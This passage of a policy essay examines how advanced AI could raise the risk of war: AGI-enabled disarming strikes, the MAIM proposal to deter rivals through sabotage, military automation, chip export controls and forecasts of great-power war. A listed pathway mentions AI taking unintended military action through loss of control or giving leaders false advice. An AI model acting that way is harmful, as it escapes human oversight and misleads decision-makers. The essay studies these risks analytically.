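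Missile defence faces similar obstacles. Some modern missiles can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can surround them with decoys. Even if a defence stopped every missile, the attacker could deliver a bomb by ship or underwater drone.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that people can judge whether a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that humans speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that policy becomes impossible to discuss if AGI can do anything at all, and that some limits are firm. For example, if a general chooses between two attack plans by tossing a coin in private, no computer can know the result in advance.

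Fearon makes a good case that no government could be sure of disarming a well-prepared rival. His argument is less reassuring about the period before the rival has prepared, because he accepts that AGI could make a first strike against existing forces more likely to succeed and that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organization. He doesn't expect these better odds to lead anyone to plan an attack in peacetime. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

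### What leaders believe

A government could attack over a threat that didn't exist, as the United States did in Iraq. In another chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. If Chinese leaders believed that an American company was about to build a weapon that could disarm China, Fearon's objections would help only if those leaders knew of them and found them convincing.

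Governments already hear such predictions. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as an AI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computer defences that it could win a cyberwar with its first strike. He also warned that the race to build AGI might trigger a conflict. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, but companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

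He describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects. One is denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A government can hide or harden its data centres and spread the work across enough sites that no single attack would stop it. Most of the cost comes at the start, and an attacker can then look for whatever the government left unprotected. Denial also works poorly against very cheap attacks, since even a small chance of success may make them worth trying.

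Punishment deters attacks by threatening retaliation. It should work well against a missile attack on American data centres, because the United States would almost certainly trace the attack and probably retaliate. It works less well against an attacker who expects to remain hidden. A threat of nuclear retaliation over a damaged computer program would also be hard to believe.

Inducement makes peace more attractive to a rival rather than making an attack less attractive. Mueller uses Japan in 1941 as an example of a government that started a disastrous war because its alternatives looked so bad. The leading country might share some of its technology or let the rival inspect its projects. But the rival may not trust that the benefits will last, and shared technology could help it carry out an attack.

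These methods can also conflict. Leaving data centres vulnerable may reassure a rival that it could stop a dangerous project, while protecting them may convince it that it will soon lose the chance. Mueller therefore favours steps with few of these drawbacks, such as better tracing of cyberattacks and removing obvious weak points.

Falling behind in AI does not necessarily make a country desperate. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States build AGI first, since China could then copy it through espionage and put it to work faster. An attack would undermine this strategy by damaging the research China hoped to copy.

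### Threats to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to use the threat of sabotage to deter each other from making a bid for superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that saw its rival making such a bid might first interfere secretly with the training of the rival's AI models. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and eventually bomb the data centres.

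*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes a scheme in which a country attacks a rival's dangerous AI project before it is finished, whereas in nuclear deterrence a country threatens to retaliate after an attack. The paper compares the scheme to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It argues that sabotage is feasible because advanced AI needs huge data centres, which give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most AI companies also have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

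*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats threatened sabotage as a possible default outcome, but one that is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. Critics doubt that either side could do these things.

#### Seeing the other side's progress

Satellites can spot a data centre, but not a better algorithm running inside it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A government that watched only chips and buildings could miss such a breakthrough. It could also mistake a large chip purchase for a bid for superintelligence when the buyer was preparing an ordinary cloud service.

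False alarms would be common if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that one large AI project in 50 is a bid for superintelligence, and that a spy agency identifies 90% of these but raises an alarm about 10% of the harmless projects. Among 1,000 projects, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in six would be correct. More spying would help, but the rival might suspect that the spies had come to steal its technology.

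Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would cause these problems, with or without a policy of sabotage. They think the threat of sabotage could push governments to accept inspections, which would make mistakes less likely. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this reasoning is circular, because a government needs to see a rival's project to make a precise threat, but needs the threat to gain access to the project. It could instead threaten something else, such as the rival's ordinary industry, but carrying out that threat would mean a much broader conflict.

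#### Deciding when to act

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors without human help. They think this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act.

Abecassis objects that AI companies could approach this line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. An AI that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research, so developers can cross the line without meaning to. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process may already be visible, because AI developers rely so heavily on AI to write their code. Neither the United States nor China has treated this as a reason for sabotage.

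Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and although the threshold is unclear, no country has tested it by bringing down the American power grid. But an unclear line is more dangerous for AI. Countries rarely have a good peacetime reason to bring down another's grid, whereas AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep improving their models, so they will keep moving towards the line.

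#### Whether sabotage would work

Secret sabotage would probably delay an AI project rather than end it. Abecassis notes that developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to an undamaged version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

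Even effective sabotage might be a weak deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose a country has a 30% chance of finishing before its rival can stop it. If failure leaves it no worse off than giving up, it may as well try. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten further harm, which increases the danger of war.

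Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the policy has to stop every project. The threat of sabotage could push a country towards slower and less dangerous ways of developing AI, and force it to spend money on protection. If the country hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would also learn something about its intentions.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient so that attacking it looks pointless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurances. But a rival that relies on being able to sabotage data centres might see spare ones and better security as aggressive, even if the country paying for them sees them as defensive.

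#### Whether sabotage would escalate

The danger of escalation could discourage sabotage, which would make peace more likely but threats of sabotage less believable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than risk nuclear war by attacking an American AI project.

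Secrecy makes the effect of sabotage harder to predict. An attacker who expects nobody to trace the attack has less to fear, so sabotage becomes more likely. The victim may find it easier to avoid retaliating, or may blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can slow a project even if nobody knows who did it, but it works poorly as a warning if the victim takes it for an accident.

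The two governments would also have to understand the threat in much the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the threat of sabotage can deter only if key decision-makers already believe it will be carried out. They also expect any such arrangement to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would let countries build dangerous AI with less equipment. A country might then see bombing a data centre as its last chance to act. But they think an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so the flaws in deterrence by sabotage don't show that governments would be safer without it.

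### Losing wealth or losing the deterrent

An economic lead and the ability to disarm a rival are very different threats, although people often call both "winning" the AI race. If AI made the American economy three times as large as China's, China would lose influence and export markets. But it could still retaliate against American cities with nuclear weapons, so the United States could not safely invade it. A country that lost its nuclear deterrent would lose that protection, even if its economy was still growing quickly.

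The main argument for expecting an attack is that rivals would fear losing that deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals would feel threatened by "superweapons" and by a possible end to nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney define a decisive advantage as one that even nuclear-armed states could not resist. They doubt that reaching superintelligence first would provide it, because the leader might be only months ahead, its rival might steal the model, and the rival's nuclear weapons would probably survive.

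Arnold includes economic dominance among the threats, but pairs it with military dominance. Mueller lists explosive growth among the gains that believers in AGI expect, and thinks a government might consider an attack if falling behind seemed to threaten its country's position as a leading power. The preventive-war condition suggests that this motive would be too weak for a nuclear war but might be enough for sabotage. A country could delay its rival's growth with little immediate harm to itself, and its leaders might persuade themselves that the rival would not retaliate.

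If growth makes one country much richer, it can afford more satellites, submarines and missile defences, and its rival may fear that it will keep building until it has a first-strike capability. But Fearon's point about countermeasures applies here too, because hiding a few more weapons may cost much less than finding them. A growth gap is therefore more likely to lead to an expensive nuclear arms race than to a deliberate nuclear attack.

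The leader in AI might also consider using force. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might fight to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to rivals. A country that believed its lead was temporary might attack before its rivals caught up. If those rivals had nuclear weapons, it would face the same danger of retaliation.

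### What the United States and China appear to believe

American leaders often talk as if the AI race will decide everything. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

His government's actions fit a milder belief. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened limits on exporting advanced chips and has allowed China to buy Nvidia's H200 chips under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to allow these sales if it expected China to use AI to disarm the United States within a few years. The sales make more sense if American leaders see AI mainly as a contest for markets and influence, or are confident of staying ahead.

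China is not obviously racing for superintelligence, at least in public. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes "almost entirely" from people and organizations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government sees AI as a matter of national survival. Chinese leaders could be hiding their plans, but neither country has yet imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons development.

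A preventive attack is unlikely for now because, according to Rendall and colleagues, policymakers probably regard superintelligence as science fiction. They warn that the danger would grow if one side saw clear evidence of an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves itself. Leaders do sometimes risk nuclear war to prevent a shift in power, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. At least one analyst has already urged the US government to consider striking Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first.

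Data centres have also become targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Iran was attacking American interests in a war already under way, so this is weak evidence of whether a country would start a war to stop an AI project. But it makes attacks on data centres easier to imagine and gives governments a reason to plan for them.

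Taiwan is a more likely place for AI to help start a war between nuclear powers. China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Fearon thinks that nuclear weapons protect a country's core territory much better than they protect places it cares about less. He also thinks that better targeting from AGI might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. War could start if each government thought that the island had become more valuable and that the other would back down first, even if neither believed that AI could disarm the other.

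## How automation changes the costs and gains of fighting

Nuclear weapons would make a war between great powers ruinous, but most wars involve at least one country without them. Leaders considering such a war weigh the soldiers, factories and trade they could lose against what they might win, and automation could change both.

### What war does to an economy

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 60 countries since 1870 to track economies after a war begins. It uses the locations of 1,737 battles to distinguish countries where armies fought from those that only sent troops abroad. In a war of average intensity, casualties, including the wounded and prisoners, equal about 2% of the population of the country where the fighting takes place. Output there falls almost 10% below its pre-war trend within about four years, and prices rise about 20% above their pre-war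 trend. Full recovery takes about twelve years, although half of all wars last two years or less.

A country that fights only on foreign soil loses little or no output on average, probably because military spending makes up for lost trade. Output overstates how well the country is doing, since building missiles adds to it without making anyone better off. But a government that expects to fight abroad has good reason to think it will escape the worst damage. A country where the war is fought suffers even if it wins, and countries that stay out of the war can suffer too. If a country's imports from the battlefield were worth 3% of its GDP before the war, its output falls by about 2%.

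These figures come from economies in which people did most of the work. If machines did that work, bombing could do more economic damage. In a standard economic model where 40% of income goes to the owners of machines and buildings, destroying a tenth of those assets cuts output by about 4%. If the owners' share is 80%, the same attack cuts output by about 8%. But an automated economy might also rebuild faster. Regaining that 8% would take almost three years at 3% annual growth but only about four months at 30%.

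A fast-growing country also has more to lose if war interrupts its growth. If war stopped growth for a year, an economy that would otherwise have grown by 30% would end the year 23% smaller than in peacetime, compared with 3% smaller for one that would have grown by 3%. This should make the leader in an AI boom more cautious, but it gives a rival that is falling behind a reason to interrupt the boom.

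### Machines in place of soldiers

Leaders may start wars more readily if fewer of their own people would die. In the earlier bargaining example, war cost the other side 10% of the prize, and compromise became impossible if a leader who bore none of the costs stood to gain more than that personally. If machines reduced the other side's cost to 2%, a personal gain of just over 2% would be enough. In the example of preventive war, lowering the cost from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the loss of power that would prompt an attack from 14 percentage points to 10.

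Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report, recommends that American forces use AI to field larger numbers of weapons and to deceive the enemy. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one of its examples, in which 300 excellent robotic fighters meet 950 cheap ones. Each of the excellent aircraft is nine times as lethal, but the cheap force wins. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, which multiplies the quality of each aircraft by the square of their number:

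9 × 300² = 810,000, while 1 × 950² = 902,500.

A larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. By the same law, about 300 of the cheap aircraft would survive. The law exaggerates the advantage of numbers because it assumes that every aircraft can attack every enemy aircraft, which real air forces can seldom arrange.

Robotic aircraft don't need trained pilots, and an air force can store them for years, like missiles. A rich country with few willing recruits could therefore turn its wealth into military strength faster, giving its rivals less time to adjust. The RAND report also predicts that AI will help armies hide, for example by coordinating decoys and fake radio traffic. Governments would then find it harder to judge each other's strength and be more likely to miscalculate. But an attacker that can't find its targets also has less hope of winning quickly.

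Ukraine has used military robots on a larger scale than almost any other country but is still short of soldiers. Kevliuk, Favorska and Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *Rethinking Ukraine's Manpower Challenge*, report that Ukrainian officials think robots could cut losses by roughly 30%, but they still call infantry indispensable. According to an article in The American Prospect, each small attack drone needs a team of three or four trained soldiers, and in some sectors these teams die in greater numbers than the infantry. The analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman, cited in the newsletter Trench Art, estimate that some sectors have as few as six infantry soldiers per kilometre of front, where several hundred would once have been normal. Yet the Ukrainian armed forces as a whole still employ roughly a million people.

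Ground robots have improved quickly. In late 2025, one armed with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. People operated it remotely and serviced it every 48 hours. The article argues that only soldiers can clear and hold a town, but by mid-2026 Ukrainian forces were increasingly using ground robots to capture territory as well, according to the Hoover Institution. Each robot costs about $24,000, so 77 cost as much as one armoured infantry vehicle. A Ukrainian corps commander quoted in a Lowy Institute article thinks units that use robots well could need 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and perhaps 80% fewer eventually.

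An army that cut its frontline infantry by 80% would still need many people to operate, supply and repair its machines. The United States is also further behind in automating its forces than Ukraine's experience might suggest. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that American forces still use AI mostly for narrow tasks, such as helping people process intelligence data. For now, then, automation does little to help a state carry out a large invasion without losing many lives. It could also make invasions less likely to succeed. Near Kupyansk in late 2025, Ukraine had few soldiers at the front but used drones and artillery to reverse a Russian offensive.

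Automation probably encourages limited attacks more than larger ones, since limited attacks need few people on the ground. Experts on a Hoover Institution podcast argue that people debating unmanned weapons pay too little attention to how these weapons help governments manage the long-term economic and political burden of war. But that burden doesn't disappear. The 2026 war with Iran was expensive and unpopular even though few American troops had died.

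Unmanned weapons can also make it easier for leaders not to retaliate. When Trump called off a strike on Iran in 2019, he said that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to Iran's shooting down of an unmanned surveillance drone. The coming election may also have influenced him, but restraint would have been much harder to defend if a pilot had died. Automation might therefore lead to more small attacks while making each one less likely to become a war.

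### What a conqueror could take

The British writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable, because modern wealth depended on credit and trade that an invader would disrupt. Later writers made a similar argument about knowledge, since an invader can seize a software company's offices, but its engineers may leave or do as little work as possible. Peter Liberman objected in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers had profited from industrial economies, as Nazi Germany did in occupied France. Stephen Brooks replied in *Producing Security* (2005) that companies now spread production over so many countries that an invader of one rich country would capture only part of it.

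If machines do the work that skilled people do now, AI could weaken the argument that conquering a knowledge-based economy is unprofitable. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year. After an invasion, many of its skilled workers leave and output falls to 40. The remaining population needs 25 to live on and the occupation costs 20, so the conqueror loses 5 a year. If machines do most of the work and survive the invasion, output might fall only to 80, and the conqueror would gain 35. If robots also halved the cost of the occupation, the gain would be 45.

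However, the defenders could destroy the machines before losing them. In the same example, if they destroyed enough to cut output to 40, a conqueror who paid the full cost of occupation would again lose 5. A trained AI model is even easier to keep from an invader, because its owner can delete it in seconds. A rival also does not need an army to obtain one, since spies can steal a copy. Energy, minerals and land are much harder to destroy or move. If AI makes electricity and metals more valuable, the places that have them become more attractive to an invader.

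Economic gain is a common motive for war but rarely the only one. Federle and colleagues read historical accounts of each interstate war in their data and found that long-run economic aims, such as control of resources or trade routes, played a part in 35 wars, and nationalism in 57.

#### Taiwan's chip factories

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including those that Nvidia designs for AI. Taiwan's chip industry could affect whether China attacks, but it is not the main reason for the dispute, since China claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips.

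China would struggle to run these factories after an invasion. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories rely on a constant exchange with foreign suppliers of materials, software and spare parts. He had an obvious interest in discouraging an attack, but the factories do depend on foreign suppliers. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it would presumably stop servicing them.

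A government could still want to stop production that it can't take over. Suppose American companies receive 100 units of new AI chips a year, 80 of them from Taiwan, and Chinese companies receive 20, 5 of them from Taiwan. If the Taiwanese factories closed, American companies would receive 20 and Chinese companies 15, so the American advantage in new chips would shrink from 5:1 to 4:3. Both sides would be worse off, but a government worried mainly about falling behind might accept that. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the advantage in total computing power would shrink more slowly.

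The economic damage from a war over Taiwan is a strong reason for China not to start one. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its yearly output, and China would lose much of its trade with rich countries. People who call the chip industry Taiwan's "silicon shield" think this damage deters China and gives other countries a reason to defend the island.

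TSMC is now building factories in the United States. As more production moves there, China would gain less by stopping production in Taiwan, which makes an attack less attractive. But the United States would also lose less by abandoning the island, which makes an attack less risky for China. The net effect on the danger of war is therefore uncertain.

### Trade and the expectation of trade

In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that markets explain much of the peace that others credit to democracy. Rich countries have less reason to take land from their neighbours, although they can also afford to fight farther away. Open financial markets help governments show that their threats are serious. Threatening war frightens investors, so a leader who repeats the threat despite the economic losses is probably not bluffing, and the other side can make concessions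 before anyone fights. Allan Dafoe later found problems in Gartzke's statistics and argued that democracy still mattered once they were corrected.

An AI boom could strengthen this kind of signal in a country whose AI companies rely on private investors, because a threat of war could quickly bring down the companies' share prices. The signal would be weaker where the state pays for the data centres.

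Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that a country's expectations about future trade matter more to whether it goes to war than how much it trades today. A country that relies on imports and expects them to continue has a good reason to keep the peace. If it expects to lose them, the same dependence gives it a reason to fight for secure supplies.

Suppose trade is worth 10 to a country if it continues. If the other side cuts it off, the country loses 20, because it has built its industries around the imports. The table compares the expected value of trade for this country and for one that is only a fifth as dependent because it has automated factories.

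| Chance that trade continues | High dependence | Low dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +7 | +1.4 |
| 70% | +1 | +0.2 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 |

Automation could make countries less dependent on each other by bringing production home. Many companies put factories in poorer countries to save on wages, and would have less reason to do so if robots did the work. By Copeland's reasoning, lower dependence would weaken the peace between countries that trust each other to keep trading, and reduce the danger of war between countries that don't. Tariffs to protect jobs would have a similar effect if other governments expected them to last.

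But robots and data centres need advanced chips, rare-earth magnets and other products that only a few countries supply. Trade in clothes and furniture might shrink while each country grows more dependent on a few products that a rival could withhold.

#### The chip and mineral controls of 2025 and 2026

The United States and China have both withheld such products, then partly eased the restrictions. China restricted exports of some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls in October. It paused the measures for a year after Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and then extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American government also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export controls to affiliates of companies already on its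 lists, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

American policy on AI chips has been just as changeable. In January 2026 the government stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began judging each application separately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter, but Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that it had stopped shipping them by mid-November.

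That month the United States also began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese developers from using data centres there over the internet (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). Members of Congress want to add further controls to the annual defence bill (Wen, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026).

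On Copeland's theory, this pattern is worrying because neither country can count on supplies from the other for more than a few months at a time. Both are likely to respond by making more at home. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites Chinese experts who say American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. If that move succeeds, China will have less to fear from American controls, but it will also lose less by breaking with the United States. The danger is greater before then, while China still needs foreign chips and expects to lose them. Effective controls could add to the danger by widening the growth gap.

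The controls have also shown each government how much the other can hurt it, and so far they have led to negotiations instead of threats of force. China's position is much less desperate than Japan's was after the oil embargo of 1941, because China makes some AI chips itself and can keep using those it has already bought. Japan could hope to replace the lost oil by capturing wells in Southeast Asia, whereas China could not end a chip shortage by invading Taiwan if Liu is right about TSMC's factories.

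## Estimating which effects are largest

Severe unemployment seems more likely than an extreme growth gap, but a growth gap could raise the risk of war much more if it happened. To compare them, we can multiply the probability of each scenario by the rise in risk that it would cause. If a scenario has probability p and would raise the risk of war by a fraction r, the expected risk is the baseline risk multiplied by

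(1 − p) + p(1 + r) = 1 + pr.

The scenario therefore adds pr to the baseline.

### An illustrative comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance of severe unemployment, which would raise the risk of war by 10%. This possibility adds 0.3 × 10% = 3% to the baseline risk. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of an extreme growth gap, which would triple the risk (a rise of 200%). This adds 0.1 × 200% = 20%, almost seven times as much.

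If each scenario instead raised the risk by 50%, unemployment would add 15% and the growth gap 5%. With these probabilities, the growth gap matters more only if it would raise the risk more than three times as much as unemployment would.

All these percentages are relative to the baseline. If the chance of war over the next decade were otherwise 10%, a 20% increase would bring it to 12%, not 30%.

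The formula assumes each effect lasts for the whole period. A growth gap might be dangerous for only a few years, until the rival caught up or adjusted to being weaker. If the gap tripled the risk for four years out of 20, the average risk over the 20 years would rise by 40%, and the gap would add only 4% to the baseline. Unemployment that changed a country's politics for all 20 years would still add 3%.

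The two scenarios may also lead to different kinds of war. Leaders gambling to stay in office have more reason to attack weak states, while an extreme growth gap matters most between great powers. Suppose that the baseline for a decade is five smaller wars, each killing 10,000 people, and a 10% chance of a great-power war that would kill 10 million. Raising the number of smaller wars by 3% adds 1,500 expected deaths. Raising the chance of the great-power war from 10% to 12% adds 200,000, and even a rise to 10.1% adds 10,000. Anyone who cares mainly about the number of deaths should therefore focus on great-power war, even though smaller wars are far more common.

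### Evidence and guesses

| Input | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Chance of severe unemployment | Conflicting forecasts; AI has not yet caused mass unemployment anywhere |
| Its effect on leaders' willingness to fight | Many studies with conflicting results, some pointing to a lower risk |
| Its effect through nationalist governments | Evidence for most of the separate steps, but not for the whole chain |
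| Chance of an extreme growth gap | Economic models; no large economy has sustained 30% growth |
| Its effect on the risk of war | Theory, statistics and a few cases, mostly from slower shifts or before nuclear weapons |
| Chance that AI could disarm a nuclear power | Expert argument only |
| Effect of cheaper fighting | Theory and early reports from Ukraine |

The best-supported conclusion is that ordinary downturns have little effect on the risk of war on average. That makes it hard for mass job loss to add as much risk as the growth gap in the first example. If mass job loss has a 30% chance of happening, it would have to raise the risk of war by two thirds to add the same 20% to the baseline. In the earlier example of nationalist governments, it raised the risk by between an eighth and almost half, so with the same 30% chance it would add about 4% to 14%.

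The numbers for the growth gap are closer to pure guesses. If the chance of a gap were 1% instead of 10%, and a gap tripled the risk of war, it would add only 2% to the overall risk. The ranking depends heavily on whether AI can make one great power grow much faster than another for several years, and we can't learn that from studies of past wars. Experts also disagree about what would follow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make preventive war less likely, notes that writers on the subject "vary dramatically" in how likely they think preventive war is.

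### Six ways AI could lead to war

Four researchers at RAND, Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, considered a wider set of possibilities in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025):

- AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders fear that a rival will gain such an advantage, and consider attacking to prevent it.
- AI lowers the human and material costs of war, so aggression looks easier.
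- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders turn people's frustration against another country.
- AI takes military action that nobody intended, through an accident or loss of control, and starts or worsens a crisis.
- AI tools give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice, and the leaders miscalculate.

They concluded that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection.

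These restraints work better against some of the six dangers than others. Nuclear deterrence is a strong reason to doubt a preventive war between the United States and China, but it does little to protect a weak country without nuclear allies. Human oversight can stop an AI system from firing by mistake, but it is less useful when the system has given the person in charge false information.

Diversionary war is also less likely because leaders in trouble have many easier ways to respond and usually can't count on a large rally in public support. A shift in power or bad advice could raise the risk of war even under a popular leader who doesn't want one. This is a reason to worry more about those two effects than about diversion, although a diversionary war could still be very destructive, even if it is unlikely.

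AI could increase the risk of war by a large proportion even if war remained unlikely. If AI raised the chance of a major war in the next decade from 10% to 12%, the risk would grow by a fifth, but such a war would still be unlikely and most of the risk would have nothing to do with AI.

Some experts worry more about distorted judgement. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation during a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more hopeful about AI's role. The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest, since the danger Slovic and Lin describe comes largely from people making bad decisions with AI's help.

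### Forecasts of great-power war

Forecasts give a rough baseline for the risk of a major war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 3,300 people put the chance at 22% in *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, though the site has also shown 25%. Only a war that kills at least 10 million people would count.

About 400 forecasters on the same site gave a 10% chance in answer to Stevens's (2021) question, *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* *Great power war*, a guide from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, contains an older estimate of about one in three for any great-power war in roughly 30 years. The table converts these estimates to yearly chances, assuming that the risk stays constant.

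| War | Chance over the whole period | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| World war with at least 10 million deaths, before 2050 | 22% | 1.0% |
| War between the United States and Russia, before 2050 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Any great-power war, within 30 years | 33% | 1.3% |

Wars like these are too rare for anyone to have a good record of predicting them decades ahead. The forecasts also already allow for some effect from AI. Metaculus lists the arrival of AGI among the factors that raise the risk, and 80,000 Hours considered that AI could change the balance of power. Adding AI's effect to these figures would therefore count it twice. If AI raised the baseline risk by 23%, as in the first example, and the 22% forecast already included this increase, the chance of war without AI would be about 18%, and AI would account for the other four percentage points.

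Foreign policy experts sound more pessimistic. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke et al., 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of 447 people, more than 40% of whom expected a world war within ten years. That figure is the share who expected a war, not the probability they gave it. If everyone's estimate had risen from 45% to 55%, the share expecting a war would probably have gone from none to nearly all.

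Their answers suggest they worry more about rivalry than unemployment. Seventy percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within the decade. Of those who expected a world war, 43% thought it would start over Taiwan or in the nearby seas. Fourteen percent chose job losses and disruption from new technology as the biggest threat to global prosperity, up from 6% a year earlier. The survey had no direct question about whether unemployment could lead to war.

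Most respondents (58%) also expected China to be the world's leading economic power by 2036. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, economics researchers at the Atlantic Council, think this is probably wrong. They calculate that at 2025 growth rates China's economy would not overtake the American one until 2041, and note that most AI investment is going to the United States. So some respondents may be wrong about how power will shift.

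### Whether small wars lead to larger ones

Even if AI mostly caused small wars, it could make great-power war more likely, because small wars sometimes draw in great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) estimates this risk by multiplying four numbers: how many smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and how often they fail to defuse that pressure.

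They don't put figures on most of these, but invented ones show how the method works. Suppose ten smaller conflicts begin in a decade, great powers back opposite sides in 20% of them, 10% of those lead to a dangerous confrontation, and the great powers defuse 90% of the confrontations. The expected number of great-power wars is

10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02,

or about a 2% chance in the decade. If diversion made smaller conflicts 3% more common, the chance would rise only to 2.06%. If the great powers defused 85% of confrontations instead of 90%, it would rise to 3%. On these numbers, AI's effect on how governments manage crises would matter much more than a few additional small wars.

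During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in dozens of conflicts without going to war with each other. Kempkey and colleagues treat this as a base rate of zero for great-power war. The rate would be above zero if the Korean War counts as a great-power war. Even if it doesn't, the record is consistent with a fairly high risk. If there had been 40 such conflicts, each with a 5% chance of causing a superpower war, there would have been a 13% chance that none did.

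Kempkey and colleagues think the superpowers avoided war, sometimes narrowly, by managing crises well. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. These false alarms are better evidence that accidents are dangerous than that small wars are, since a warning system can fail whether or not anyone is fighting.

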